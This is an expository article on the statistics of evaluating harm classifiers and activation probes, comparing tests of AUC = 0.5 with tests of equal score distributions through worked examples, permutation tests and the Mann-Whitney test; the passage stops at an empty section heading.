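# Testing whether a safety classifier or probe separates harmful from benign cases: AUC = 0.5 or equal score distributions?

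## Scores, the ROC curve, the AUC and two different null hypotheses

A harm classifier is a program that gives a numerical score to a piece of text, such as a request to a chatbot or the chatbot's reply. A higher score marks the text as more likely to be harmful. An activation probe is a small model that produces the same kind of score from a language model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes the text. AI companies use classifiers and probes to monitor deployed models for misuse, such as attempts to get help with a cyberattack.

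Anyone building such a monitor has to check whether harmful cases score higher than benign ones. The usual summary is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case outscores a randomly chosen benign one. An AUC of 1 means that every harmful case outscores every benign case, and a score unrelated to harm would have an AUC of 0.5. On a finite set of test cases, even an unrelated score usually has an AUC slightly above or below 0.5, so researchers need a statistical test to tell a real difference from chance. The standard test comes from *On a Test of Whether one of Two Random Variables is Stochastically Larger* (Mann and Whitney, 1947), which developed an earlier proposal by Frank Wilcoxon.

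Mann and Whitney proposed their test to check whether two groups have the same distribution. Other writers treat it as a test of whether the AUC is 0.5, which is a different hypothesis. The operator of a monitor may care about neither hypothesis, because the monitor raises alarms at one threshold, while the AUC averages over all thresholds.

### From score to alarm

The simplest activation probe is linear. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes a probe that multiplies each token's list by a fixed list of weights, adds up the products, and averages the totals over the text. Training on labelled examples sets the weights. The logistic function then maps the average to a score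 between 0 and 1, and the system raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold τ. The monitored model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation.

Classifiers that work on the text itself produce their scores in other ways. OpenAI's moderation service for developers returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of several categories, such as harassment or violence, along with a yes-or-no flag. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) uses the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 and takes the log probability of the verdict "unsafe" minus the log probability of "safe". This difference can be any number, positive or negative. The scale does not affect the AUC, which depends only on which of two cases scores higher.

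Some monitors give a verdict but no score. Kramár and colleagues also tested language models that they simply prompted to classify a request as harmful, yes or no. Mishra and colleagues treat a model's own refusals as a detector of this kind, which flags whatever the model declines to answer. Such a detector has one hit rate and one false-alarm rate, whereas a score has a different pair of rates for each threshold.

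The score distributions also depend on what counts as a case. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a probe that computes a new score at every token and raises an alarm at the first token over the threshold. To evaluate it, they cut conversations into chunks, each covering a distinct request, action or explanation, and gave each chunk its highest token score. They counted a conversation as flagged if any of its chunks crossed the threshold. The probe therefore has one distribution of scores over chunks and another over conversations, and a longer conversation has more chances to produce a high maximum.

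A false alarm rate depends on the population as much as on the threshold. Alfano and colleagues set their thresholds to flag at most 5% of the benign conversations in a validation set. At those thresholds, the probe flagged 5.44% of the benign conversations in their test set but 0.56% of 3,217 benign coding sessions from another source.

### The ROC curve and the AUC

Write X for the score of a randomly drawn benign case and Y for the score of a randomly drawn harmful one. The distribution function F gives, for every number t, the probability that X is at most t, and G does the same for Y. If the monitor flags every score above t, then

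FPR(t) = P(X > t) = 1 − F(t)

TPR(t) = P(Y > t) = 1 − G(t)

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign cases that the monitor flags, and the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful cases that it flags. A threshold together with its two rates is an operating point. As the threshold drops from the top of the scale to the bottom, both rates rise from 0 to 1. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this path, with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical. *An overview of methods for receiver operating characteristic analysis* (Dowd, Blette and colleagues, 2024) traces the method back to electrical engineers who wanted to detect enemy objects on battlefields. If the score is unrelated to harm, the monitor flags equal shares of both groups at every threshold, so the curve is the diagonal from bottom left to top right. If the score separates the groups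 perfectly, the curve runs straight up the left side and then along the top.

Suppose five benign cases score 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.60, and four harmful cases score 0.30, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. With the threshold at 0.50, the monitor flags three of the four harmful cases and one of the five benign ones, so the TPR is 0.75 and the FPR is 0.20. The table shows the two rates as the threshold drops past each score in turn.

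| Threshold has just passed | Type of case | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | – | 0 | 0 |
| 0.90 | harmful | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.70 | harmful | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | benign | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | harmful | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 0.40 | benign | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| 0.35 | benign | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 0.30 | harmful | 0.60 | 1 |
| 0.20 | benign | 0.80 | 1 |
| 0.10 | benign | 1 | 1 |

These points form a staircase when plotted. Each harmful case moves it up by a quarter, and each benign case moves it right by a fifth.

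We can find the AUC by comparing every harmful case with every benign case, which makes 4 × 5 = 20 pairs, and counting the pairs in which the harmful case scores higher. The harmful score 0.30 exceeds two benign scores, 0.55 exceeds four, and 0.70 and 0.90 each exceed all five, so the count is 2 + 4 + 5 + 5 = 16. This count is the Mann-Whitney statistic U. Dividing it by the number of pairs gives the sample AUC, 16/20 = 0.80. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (Gneiting and Vogel, 2018) proposes a verbal scale on which an AUC between 0.75 and 0.85 is "substantial" and one of 0.50 or below is "abysmal".

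The area under the staircase is the same figure. Each benign score moves the curve right by 1/5 and adds a column whose height is the TPR at that point, the share of harmful scores above that benign score. From left to right the heights are 2/4, 3/4, 3/4, 4/4 and 4/4. The numerators count the harmful scores above each benign score and again add up to 16, so the area is 16 × 1/4 × 1/5 = 16/20. With m benign and n harmful cases, the area is always U/(mn), whatever the scores. According to the Stata Journal article *Variance of the area under the nonparametric ROC curve*, Donald Bamber showed this in 1975. Hanley and McNeil explained in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve* that, for a medical test, the area is the probability that a random diseased patient gets a more suspicious rating than a random healthy one.

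A formula in MathWorld's *Mann-Whitney U-Test* gives U from the ranks alone. In the sorted list of all nine scores, the harmful cases have ranks 3, 6, 8 and 9, which sum to 26. Subtracting 10, the smallest sum that four cases could have, gives U = 16. Replacing the score 0.90 with 0.71 would leave the ranks, and therefore U, unchanged.

Ties count half. They are common in practice, since many classifiers give coarse scores; the language models that Alfano and colleagues compared with their probe graded each chunk with a whole number from 0 to 100. Suppose the harmful case at 0.55 had scored 0.60 instead, level with a benign case. It would beat four benign cases and tie with one, U would be 16.5, and the AUC 0.825. On the graph the threshold now passes both cases at once, so the curve runs in a slanted line from (0, 0.50) to (0.20, 0.75), and the area under that line is halfway between what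 the two possible orders would give. The line has a practical meaning too, as Gneiting and Vogel explain: a monitor can reach any point on it by flagging the tied cases at random. For the population from which the cases come, the definition is

AUC = P(Y > X) + ½ P(Y = X)

and the 0.80 above is an estimate of that quantity from nine cases.

An AUC below 0.5 means that benign cases tend to score higher than harmful ones. Some formulas lose this information. Dowd and colleagues' formula for the sample AUC always returns at least 0.5, as if the analyst were free to reverse the scale. A harm monitor's scale has a fixed direction, so an AUC of 0.3 should be reported as 0.3.

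### Null hypotheses, size, power and consistency

A null hypothesis is a claim about F and G that researchers try to refute with data. They compute a statistic such as U and reject the null when its value falls in a range that would be improbable if the null were true.

With nine scores, we can work out that range by hand. If F = G and there are no ties, the four harmful cases are equally likely to occupy any of the 126 possible sets of four places in the ranking. The values U = 0, 1, 19 and 20 each occur in one arrangement, so a test that rejects at these values rejects in 4 of 126 arrangements, or 3.2%. If it also rejected at U = 2 and U = 18, it would reject in 8 of 126, or 6.3%, which is above the usual 5% limit. The test therefore does not reject at the observed U of 16. In 24 of the 126 arrangements, or 19%, U is at least as far from its middle value of 10 as the observed value is.

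The size of a test is how often it rejects a true null. This test has a nominal size of 5%, the rate its user intends, but an actual size of 3.2%, because so few cases can be arranged in only a limited number of ways. When many pairs of F and G satisfy a null, the rejection rate may vary between pairs, so a test can stay at or below 5% for some and exceed it for others.

Power is the probability that a test rejects a false null. It depends on the number of cases and on how the null is false. Suppose each harmful score behaves like the highest of four benign scores. The true AUC is then 0.80, because the highest of five benign draws has a four-in-five chance of being among any given four. The test with four harmful and five benign cases still rejects only about 24% of the time, so a failure to reject with so little data is weak evidence that a monitor is useless.

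A test is consistent against a departure from the null if its power approaches 1 as both samples grow. Mann and Whitney proved that their test is consistent when one distribution function lies above the other at every point. Van Dantzig (1951), in *On the Consistency and the Power of Wilcoxon's Two Sample Test*, extended the proof to every pair of continuous distributions for which P(Y > X) differs from ½. Van Dantzig also showed that, at small significance levels, the test is not consistent against any other departure.

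### Equal distributions and an AUC of 0.5

The equality null is the hypothesis that the two score distributions are equal, F = G. Clémençon, Limnios and Vayatis (2021) state in *Concentration Inequalities for Two-Sample Rank Processes with Application to Bipartite Ranking* that this holds if and only if the ROC curve lies on the diagonal. The AUC null is the hypothesis that the AUC is 0.5, which means that half of the unit square lies under the ROC curve, whatever the curve's shape.

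If the two score distributions are equal (F = G), the AUC is 0.5. A harmful score and a benign score are then independent draws from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the higher. Ties do not change this, because the AUC counts each one as half.

The reverse does not hold, and a pair of normal distributions is enough to prove it. Let benign scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let harmful scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The difference Y − X is then normal too, with mean 0 and variance 1 + 4 = 5. It is symmetric about zero, so P(Y > X) is exactly ½. Yet the distributions plainly differ: 15.9% of harmful scores exceed 2, against 2.3% of benign ones. Gneiting and Vogel's formula covers every case of this kind. Rearranged, it reads

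AUC = Φ( (μ_Y − μ_X) / √(σ_X² + σ_Y²) )

where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations of the two groups and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Equal means give Φ(0) = ½ whatever the spreads. A score confined to the range from 0 to 1 cannot be normal, but a probe's output before it goes through the logistic function can be, and since that function preserves order the AUC stays the same. Grendár (2025), in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination*, simulated an extreme version, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 3 and 1,000 cases in each group. Over 10,000 repetitions the sample AUC averaged 0.5000, with a standard deviation of 0.0155.

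Stochastic dominance helps identify which unequal pairs of distributions can have an AUC of 0.5. Harmful scores dominate benign scores if G(t) ≤ F(t) for every t. A lower distribution function means higher scores, because less of the distribution lies at or below t. At every threshold, the monitor then flags at least as large a share of the harmful cases as of the benign ones, so the ROC curve never dips below the diagonal. Each quantile of the harmful scores, such as the median or the 90th percentile, is also at least as high as the same quantile of the benign scores. In the table's nine scores, the harmful scores dominate the benign ones.

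If neither distribution dominates the other, the two cross, and the ROC curve lies above the diagonal in some places and below it in others. The two normal distributions cross at 0. A threshold of 2 flags a larger share of the harmful cases than of the benign ones, as the percentages above show, but a threshold of −2 would flag 97.7% of the benign cases and only 84.1% of the harmful ones. Whether such a score is useful for detection therefore depends on the alarm threshold.

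If one group dominates and the distributions are not identical, the ROC curve never crosses the diagonal but leaves it somewhere, so the AUC cannot be exactly 0.5. Every unequal pair with an AUC of 0.5 is therefore a crossing pair, but many crossing pairs have a different AUC. In the normal example, if the mean of the harmful scores rises from 0 to 1, the distributions still cross, now at −1, and the AUC rises to 0.67.

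### Broad or narrow, weak or strong

The usual labels for these hypotheses are easy to misread. More pairs of distributions satisfy AUC = 0.5 than F = G, because every pair that satisfies F = G also satisfies AUC = 0.5, as do many crossing pairs. Grendár, who holds that the Mann-Whitney test is really a test of the AUC, nevertheless calls F = G "too broad" a null and AUC = 0.5 the "narrower" one. These labels make sense as descriptions of subject matter, since F = G is about two whole distributions and AUC = 0.5 is about one number.

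Dowd and colleagues call AUC = 0.5 the weak null and a ROC curve on the diagonal (equivalently, F = G) the strong null. This follows ordinary logical usage, in which a stronger claim implies more. But rejecting the weak null is the stronger finding. Rejecting F = G establishes only that harmful and benign scores differ in some respect, which might be just their spread. Rejecting AUC = 0.5 establishes that one group tends to outscore the other, and it also rules out F = G, because equal distributions always have an AUC of 0.5.

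You can't tell from a test's name which null hypothesis its user had in mind. Mann and Whitney stated theirs as equality of distributions. *How do my distributions differ?*, a recent article on permutation tests, states the null of the same test as a probability of 0.5. It pairs equality of distributions with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares the distribution functions directly. Dowd and colleagues match the nulls to the two tests in the same way. Fay and Proschan (2010) explain in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney or t-test?* that one rejection rule can serve several sets of hypotheses, and that the p-value means something different under each, so one has to check whether the rule is valid under each. The check matters for the nine scores because the rejection rate of 3.2% depends on all 126 arrangements being equally likely, which follows from F = G but not from an AUC of 0.5.

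## The case for testing that the two score distributions are equal

Mann and Whitney's null hypothesis was that two random variables have the same distribution, and the alternative they had in mind was that one is stochastically larger than the other. Neither hypothesis covers a pair of variables whose cumulative distribution functions cross.

Berry, Mielke and Johnston (2012), in *The Two-sample Rank-sum Test*, count six researchers or teams who devised equivalent versions of the rank-sum test between 1945 and 1952, and add that Gustav Deuchler had suggested essentially the same approach in 1914. In their account, the null hypothesis is that every way of dividing the ranked cases between the two groups is equally likely. This follows from F = G if the cases are independent.

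The *AUC & Mann-Whitney-U Test* lecture slides from the course Introduction to Machine Learning give the same null hypothesis, that both samples follow one unknown distribution. *ROC curves for spatial point patterns and presence-absence data* (Baddeley, Rubak and colleagues, 2025) studies maps that predict where a species or a mineral deposit will occur, and relates the AUC to a test of the hypothesis that the explanatory variables have no effect. For a harm monitor, the corresponding hypothesis is that the score is unrelated to harm.

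### Exact p-values from relabelling

If F = G and the cases are independent, the labels are unrelated to the scores. In the earlier example, the 126 ways of assigning four harmful labels to the nine scores are then equally likely. The p-value is the share of these assignments in which U is at least 16, the observed value.

| U | Ranks of the four harmful cases | Labellings |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 7 8 9 | 1 |
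| 19 | 5 7 8 9 | 1 |
| 18 | 4 7 8 9; 5 6 8 9 | 2 |
| 17 | 3 7 8 9; 4 6 8 9; 5 6 7 9 | 3 |
| 16 | 2 7 8 9; 3 6 8 9; 4 5 8 9; 4 6 7 9; 5 6 7 8 | 5 |

That makes 12 labellings out of 126, so the one-sided p-value is 0.095. A one-sided test suits a harm monitor because only high scores for harmful cases are evidence that it works. The two-sided p-value of 0.19 also includes the 12 labellings at the other end, where U is 4 or less.

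Mann and Whitney found a way to do this count without listing the labellings. Consider the highest of the nine scores. If it belongs to a harmful case, that case outscores all five benign ones and adds 5 to U, so the other eight scores must supply the remaining 11. If it belongs to a benign case, it adds nothing, and the other eight must supply all 16. Write N(a, b; u) for the number of labellings of a harmful and b benign cases that give U = u. Then

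N(4, 5; 16) = N(3, 5; 11) + N(4, 4; 16) = 4 + 1 = 5

which agrees with the last row of the table. By applying the rule over and over, Mann and Whitney tabulated U for groups of up to eight cases each. At that size its distribution is already close to normal.

The p-value is valid at any sample size and for any shape of distribution. If we sort the 126 labellings by U, the real one is equally likely to be anywhere in the list, so it has a 5% chance or less of landing in the top 5%. The same argument works for statistics other than U. *The Earth Moves, But So Does the Bias* (2026) applies it to a measure of the distance between two distributions.

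Statisticians call such a test exact, although with few cases its size may be below the nominal level. The one-sided 5% test on nine scores rejects when U is 18 or more, which happens in 4 of the 126 labellings, or 3.2%. Including U = 17 would raise the rate to 5.6%. *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests* (Chung and Romano, 2013) describes the standard way to make the size exactly 5%, which is to reject at random in the borderline case. Here the test would reject 77% of the time when U = 17. Most analysts would probably rather accept a size of 3.2% than randomize the decision.

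The same argument holds when scores are tied, although the count changes. If the harmful case at 0.55 had scored 0.60, tying with a benign case, U would be 16.5. Eight of the 126 labellings give a U at least that large, so the p-value would be 0.063.

With 500 cases in each group there are about 10²⁹⁹ labellings, far too many to list, so software shuffles the labels at random instead. If k out of M shuffles give a U at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

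(1 + k) / (1 + M)

*Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (2022) proves that this formula is valid for any number of shuffles. The extra 1 counts the real labelling along with the shuffled ones, so with 999 shuffles the p-value can't be lower than 0.001.

Independence matters as much as equal distributions in a permutation test. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) presents permutation tests as tests of exchangeability, meaning that reordering the cases leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Chunks of conversation can violate this even if F = G. If twenty chunks come from one harmful conversation, their scores will probably be similar, but a test that shuffles the chunks separately treats them as independent evidence. The test should instead shuffle whole conversations, keeping each one's chunks together.

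### Shuffling the labels through a whole pipeline

A reported AUC may be the best of many. A researcher might train a probe on every layer of a language model, try several ways of combining the token scores, and report the layer and method with the highest AUC. If 20 layers each had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be 64%. Probes on neighbouring layers tend to give similar scores, so the real chance is likely to be lower, but there is no simple formula for it.

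Label shuffling can account for the search. The relabelling argument works for any statistic that the researcher fixes before seeing the data, and the statistic can be the output of an entire program that trains probes, selects a layer and returns an AUC. The steps are:

1. Fix the whole pipeline in advance, including the candidate layers and the rule for choosing among them.
2. Run it on the real labels and record the final AUC.
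3. Shuffle the labels across all the cases, including the training cases. Then run the pipeline again from the start, so that it trains every probe afresh and makes its own choice of layer.
4. Repeat step 3 M times, let k be the number of runs with an AUC at least as high as the real one, and compute (1 + k)/(1 + M).

If the labels are unrelated to the texts, the real run is just like one of the shuffled runs. Every run is then equally likely to find a layer that separates the labels well by chance, so the comparison is fair however long the search was. It also automatically accounts for the similarity between layers. The language model's activations depend on the texts and not on the labels, so the researcher needs to compute them only once. Retraining linear probes takes little compute, but retraining a large classifier a thousand times may be impractical.

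A researcher who saves work by training the probe once, on the real labels, and then shuffling the labels among the finished scores can get a very small p-value on the training cases even when the labels are random. Suppose the researcher labels nine texts at random, four "harmful" and five "benign", and trains a linear probe on them. Each text comes with thousands of activations, and with so many numbers per case a linear probe can almost always separate any four cases from the other five. Its AUC on these cases is therefore 1, and U is 20. Only one of the 126 possible labellings of the nine fixed scores gives U = 20, so shuffling without retraining gives a p-value of 1/126, or 0.008. If the researcher retrains the probe for each of the 126 labellings, the AUC is 1 every time, and the p-value is 1.

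The shortcut fails because the scores already depend on the real labels. Training raised the scores of the four "harmful" cases, so the real labelling was not one of 126 equally likely ones. Baddeley and colleagues give a related warning that ROC curves computed from a model's own fitted probabilities are the most optimistic kind and are prone to overfitting. Choosing a layer by its AUC on the test cases creates a milder form of the same problem.

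Shuffling labels among fixed scores is valid on held-out cases that played no part in training or selection. A researcher with plenty of fresh cases therefore doesn't need to rerun the whole pipeline on shuffled labels. Rerunning the pipeline is useful when harmful examples are too scarce to set many aside.

The pipeline shuffle tests a stronger claim than F = G for one score. Its null hypothesis is that the harmful and benign inputs have the same distribution, in which case no probe could tell them apart. The same argument doesn't work for the null hypothesis that AUC = 0.5. If the inputs differ but the final probe has an AUC of 0.5, shuffling mixes two different groups, and the shuffled datasets no longer behave like the real one. Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh (2024) review tests of this kind and find their exact control of false positives very appealing, but note that it is possible only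 for a limited range of problems.

### The best possible score

For a given probe, an AUC of 0.5 and equal score distributions are different conditions. For the best possible scoring function, they are equivalent, and both hold only if harmful and benign inputs have the same distribution. *A Bipartite Ranking Approach to the Two-Sample Problem* (Clémençon, Limnios and Vayatis, 2023) states this result for inputs of any dimension, so it covers activation vectors as well as single scores.

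The proof starts from the likelihood ratio h(z)/b(z), where h(z) is the probability density of the input z among harmful cases and b(z) is its density among benign cases. Suppose a monitor may flag 5% of benign cases. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a basic result in hypothesis testing, it catches the most harmful cases by flagging the inputs with the highest ratios, since these add the most harmful cases for each benign one. The same holds for every other false positive rate, so a score that ranks inputs by their likelihood ratio has a ROC curve at least as high as any other score's at every point.

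The likelihood ratio is also the slope of this curve. As the threshold drops past a group of inputs whose ratio is 3, the TPR rises three times as much as the FPR. The inputs with the highest ratios come first, so the curve is concave: it is steepest at the start and then flattens. A concave curve from (0, 0) to (1, 1) never goes below the diagonal.

Suppose the area under this best curve is 0.5. No part of the curve lies below the diagonal, so no part can lie above it either, and the curve is the diagonal. Its slope is then 1 everywhere, so h(z) = b(z) for practically every input. Conversely, if the two groups of inputs have the same distribution, every score has the same distribution in both groups, and its AUC is 0.5.

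We can also work out how far the best AUC is from 0.5. Pool the two groups, let π be the share of harmful cases in the pool, and let η(z) be the probability that an input z from the pool is harmful. Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis, in *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics*, derive a formula for the lowest possible rate of ranking errors. In terms of the AUC, it becomes

best AUC = ½ + E|η(Z) − η(Z′)| / (4π(1 − π))

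where Z and Z′ are two independent draws from the pool. The numerator is the average difference between their probabilities of being harmful. It is zero only if practically every input has the same probability, so that reading the text gives no clue to the label. As an example, suppose that half the pool is harmful and that there are two equally common kinds of text, one with a 60% chance of being harmful and the other with a 40% chance. Two random texts are of different kinds half the time, so the average difference is 0.1, and the best AUC is 0.6.

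The theorem also gives a reason to care about differences that the AUC misses. In the earlier normal example, with equal means and unequal spreads, the AUC is 0.5. But the likelihood ratio of the score rises with distance from zero in either direction, and a monitor that ranked cases by that distance would have an AUC of 0.70. A researcher who tested only for AUC = 0.5 could discard this probe even though its scores contain usable information.

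Clémençon, Depecker and Vayatis built a test on this connection in *AUC optimization and the two-sample problem*. The analyst splits both the harmful and the benign cases into two parts and trains a scoring function on the first part to maximize AUC. The analyst then scores the second part with that function and applies the ordinary Mann-Whitney test to the scores. The test is one-sided because the best possible ROC curve never goes below the diagonal.

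The split controls false positives. The scoring function is fixed once training ends, so if harmful and benign inputs have the same distribution, the held-out scores are independent draws from one distribution and every labelling of them is equally likely. This holds for any function that training produces, and therefore also on average over all possible training samples. The split requires only one round of training, unlike the pipeline shuffle, but the cases used for training can't be used in the test.

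The power of the test depends on how well the training works. Clémençon and colleagues prove that it approaches 1 for every pair of different input distributions, provided that the AUC of the learned score approaches the best possible value. The 2023 article by Clémençon and colleagues adds a bound for finite samples. If the best score available to the learning method is close enough to the best score of all, the probability of missing a given difference falls exponentially as both parts of the data grow. The bound doesn't show where to split the data, but the article suggests using the larger share for training, for instance four-fifths.

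If this test doesn't reject, the two sets of inputs may be alike, or the training may have failed to find the difference. A rejection is also ambiguous, because the test responds to any difference between the sets. If the harmful requests came from one source and the benign ones from another, the learned score might reflect formatting or length. This problem comes from the data, so a test of AUC = 0.5 on the same cases would have it too.

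### Direction and power

Critics of the equality null point out that rejecting it doesn't establish that the AUC differs from 0.5, or in which direction. Chung and Romano make this criticism of permutation tests in general, and their main example is a comparison of two means. A permutation test can reject because the groups differ in variance and size, leading the analyst to report a difference in means that doesn't exist.

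Worse, the analyst may get the direction wrong. Suppose the test rejects far more than 5% of the time for some pair of distributions with equal means. Lowering one mean very slightly hardly changes the rejection rate, so the analyst will still often conclude that this mean is the higher one. Chung and Romano call this a type 3 error. *Asymptotically valid and exact permutation tests based on two-sample U-statistics* extends the criticism to the Mann-Whitney test, which in general does not control type 1 or type 3 errors when the distributions differ, even in large samples. For a harm monitor, a type 3 error would mean reporting that harmful cases tend to score higher when the true AUC is slightly below 0.5.

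A defender of the equality null can answer that this danger arises only when the distributions cross. Suppose that benign scores dominate harmful ones, so that the monitor has the groups the wrong way round. Clémençon and colleagues note that the two distributions can then be paired so that each harmful draw is no higher than its benign partner. Replacing every harmful score with its partner would make the distributions equal and could not lower U. The one-sided test therefore rejects no more often for this monitor than it does under F = G, which is at most 5% of the time. If one distribution dominates, as in Mann and Whitney's alternative, the test controls errors of direction at any sample size.

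This reply depends on the assumption of dominance. The sample ROC curve gives some evidence about it, but a small sample can easily hide a crossing. A claim about the AUC that doesn't assume dominance needs a different test. Chung and Romano divide the statistic by a suitable standard error before shuffling, which keeps the test exact under F = G and makes its size approximately right for the broader null in large samples.

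The other common complaint is about power. Chung and Romano observe that a test based on the difference in means is a poor test of equality because it has no power against unequal distributions with the same mean. U has a similar weakness, since van Dantzig's theorem rules out consistency at small significance levels in the same normal example. It may seem odd to call something a test of equality if it can miss such a plain difference.

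A test is valid if it seldom rejects a true null. The Mann-Whitney test is valid for the null F = G, so a rejection is good evidence that the two score distributions differ. But a valid test may not detect every departure from the null, and Fay and Proschan discuss validity and consistency separately for each interpretation of the Mann-Whitney test. A failure to reject is much weaker evidence that the distributions are the same, so an unremarkable U does not show that a probe's scores are unrelated to harm.

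The relabelling argument also works with statistics that detect other differences. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the largest vertical gap between the ROC curve and the diagonal, and in large samples it will detect any difference between the distributions. For the nine scores, the gap is 0.55, at an FPR of 0.20 and a TPR of 0.75. A gap at least that large, above or below the diagonal, occurs in 54 of the 126 labellings, so the p-value is 0.43, compared with 0.19 for the two-sided Mann-Whitney test. A test that is sensitive to every kind of difference can have less power to detect the kind that a monitor's designer expects.

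Other statistics give more weight to the top of the scale, where a monitor raises alarms. Clémençon and colleagues suggest raising each harmful case's rank to a power before adding the ranks. With squared ranks, 10 of the 126 labellings give a sum at least as large as the real one, and the one-sided p-value falls from 0.095 to 0.079. The analyst has to choose the statistic before seeing the data. Trying several and reporting the smallest p-value would be another search, which each shuffle would also have to repeat.

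## The case for testing AUC = 0.5 itself

Someone who reports an AUC of 0.80 is claiming that harmful cases tend to score higher than benign ones, and rejecting F = G is not enough to establish that. That claim seems to need a test of the AUC itself, with the right error rate whenever the AUC is 0.5, even if the two distributions differ.

The same method would also provide a confidence interval, the set of AUC values that a test would not reject. A test of F = G can't produce this interval, because F = G corresponds to only one AUC value, 0.5. *The Nonparametric Behrens-Fisher Problem in Small Samples* (Nowak, Pauly and Brunner, 2022) makes this point about the Mann-Whitney test, whose variance formula is correct only if the distributions are equal. The Behrens-Fisher problem is how to compare two groups without assuming they have the same spread.

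An AUC of 0.5 is also different from equal medians, although researchers often use the Mann-Whitney test to compare medians. *Revisiting the Brunner-Munzel test from the viewpoint of local linear approximation* (Oku, 2026) gives an example in which both groups have a median of 1 but the AUC is 0.73. Half of each group's scores fall between 0 and 1, and the other half between 1 and 2. Within each range, one group's scores cluster near the bottom and the other's near the top.

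### What the Mann-Whitney test can detect

At small significance levels, the Mann-Whitney test is consistent against AUCs other than 0.5 and nothing else. Van Dantzig's 1951 proof compares two standard deviations of the sample AUC. One is the classical standard error, which assumes F = G. For m benign and n harmful cases it is

√( (m + n + 1) / (12mn) )

The two-sided test rejects when the sample AUC is more than a fixed number of classical standard errors from 0.5, about 1.96 for a 5% test. The actual standard deviation of the sample AUC depends on the score distributions F and G. Van Dantzig showed that the actual variance is never more than three times the classical one, so the actual standard deviation is at most 1.73 times the classical standard error.

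Suppose the true AUC is 0.6. As both groups grow, the sample AUC approaches 0.6 and the rejection cutoff approaches 0.5, so the test eventually rejects almost every time. If the true AUC is 0.5, the sample AUC approaches 0.5 as well, but the cutoff stays 1.96 classical standard errors away from 0.5. The actual standard deviation of the sample AUC is at most 1.73 times the classical standard error, so in large samples a two-sided 5% test rejects at most about 26% of the time.

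Van Dantzig kept F = G as the null hypothesis, but the article's summary adds that, apart from the restriction to small significance levels, the test can count as a test of the median of X − Y. For continuous scores, that median is zero if the AUC is 0.5. Hemelrijk's *Asymptotische eigenschappen van Wilcoxon's toets*, a Dutch account of a lecture by van Dantzig, explains that the null hypothesis must still be stronger than a median of zero, because a median of zero is not enough to calculate the distribution of U. F = G is enough, as the count of 126 equally likely labellings shows.

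A footnote to van Dantzig's article reports that Erich Lehmann had just proved that U is approximately normal in large samples even when F and G differ. This result made a test of the AUC alone more feasible, but the test still needed an estimate of U's variance that did not assume F = G.

### Is AUC = 0.5 the test's real null?

Grendár goes further than van Dantzig and argues that AUC = 0.5 has always been the Mann-Whitney test's real null hypothesis. The main evidence is the simulation in which one group's scores were 30 times as spread out as the other's, yet the sample AUC centred on 0.5. Grendár reasons that a statistic for testing whether two distributions are equal should not centre on its null value when they are unequal.

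This argument confuses the null hypothesis with the alternatives that a test can detect. Suppose we test whether a die is fair by counting how many throws come up even. A loaded die that shows only 1 and 2, half of the time each, comes up even as often as a fair one, so the count can't reveal the loading. "The die is fair" is still a legitimate null hypothesis, because the test seldom rejects it when it is true. In the same way, Grendár's simulation shows that the Mann-Whitney test has little power against one kind of difference between F and G, but it doesn't show that F = G can't be the null.

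For the die, we could also adopt the weaker null that half of all throws are even. The number of even throws has the same binomial distribution for every die that satisfies this null, so the test's cutoff is correct for all of them. By contrast, the sample AUC is centred on 0.5 for every pair of distributions with an AUC of 0.5, but its spread varies from pair to pair. In Grendár's simulation its standard deviation was 0.0155, whereas the classical standard error for 1,000 cases in each group is 0.0129. A two-sided test with a nominal size of 5% would therefore reject about 10% of the time. This is evidence against calling AUC = 0.5 the null of the classical test, at least if a null must come with a correct error rate.

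Grendár recognises that the usual p-values rely on a variance derived under F = G, and proposes replacing it. The description of the accompanying R package, *wmwAUC* (Grendar, 2025), states that traditional implementations test F = G, which it calls "inappropriately broad". The disagreement is therefore partly about words. U measures departures from an AUC of 0.5, but the classical p-value is calculated assuming equal distributions. *using Wilcoxon can be dangerous (damage your conclusions)* (2017), a mailing-list post, quotes Chung and Romano as saying that the test is "actually testing" P(X ≤ Y) = ½, but is invalid for that hypothesis without a suitable standard error.

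Nowak and colleagues state the null as AUC = 0.5 and treat F = G as an additional assumption that the Mann-Whitney test makes under the null. Where that assumption is reasonable, the Mann-Whitney test is a good test of the AUC. The assumption is reasonable if harm can only shift the whole distribution of scores up or down, because an AUC of 0.5 then implies no shift, and so F = G. But a monitor's scores need not behave this way. For example, harmful requests may have a wider spread of scores than benign ones because they range from blatant to carefully disguised.

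Grendár also objects that van Dantzig paired the null F = G with the alternative that the AUC differs from 0.5, which leaves out unequal distributions with an AUC of 0.5. Leaving such a gap is not a logical error, and statisticians often do it when they have grounds for ruling out the omitted cases. But without such grounds, rejecting F = G doesn't justify accepting that the AUC differs from 0.5. This is the sound part of Grendár's case, and it holds whatever the test's real null is.

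### The variance when F and G differ

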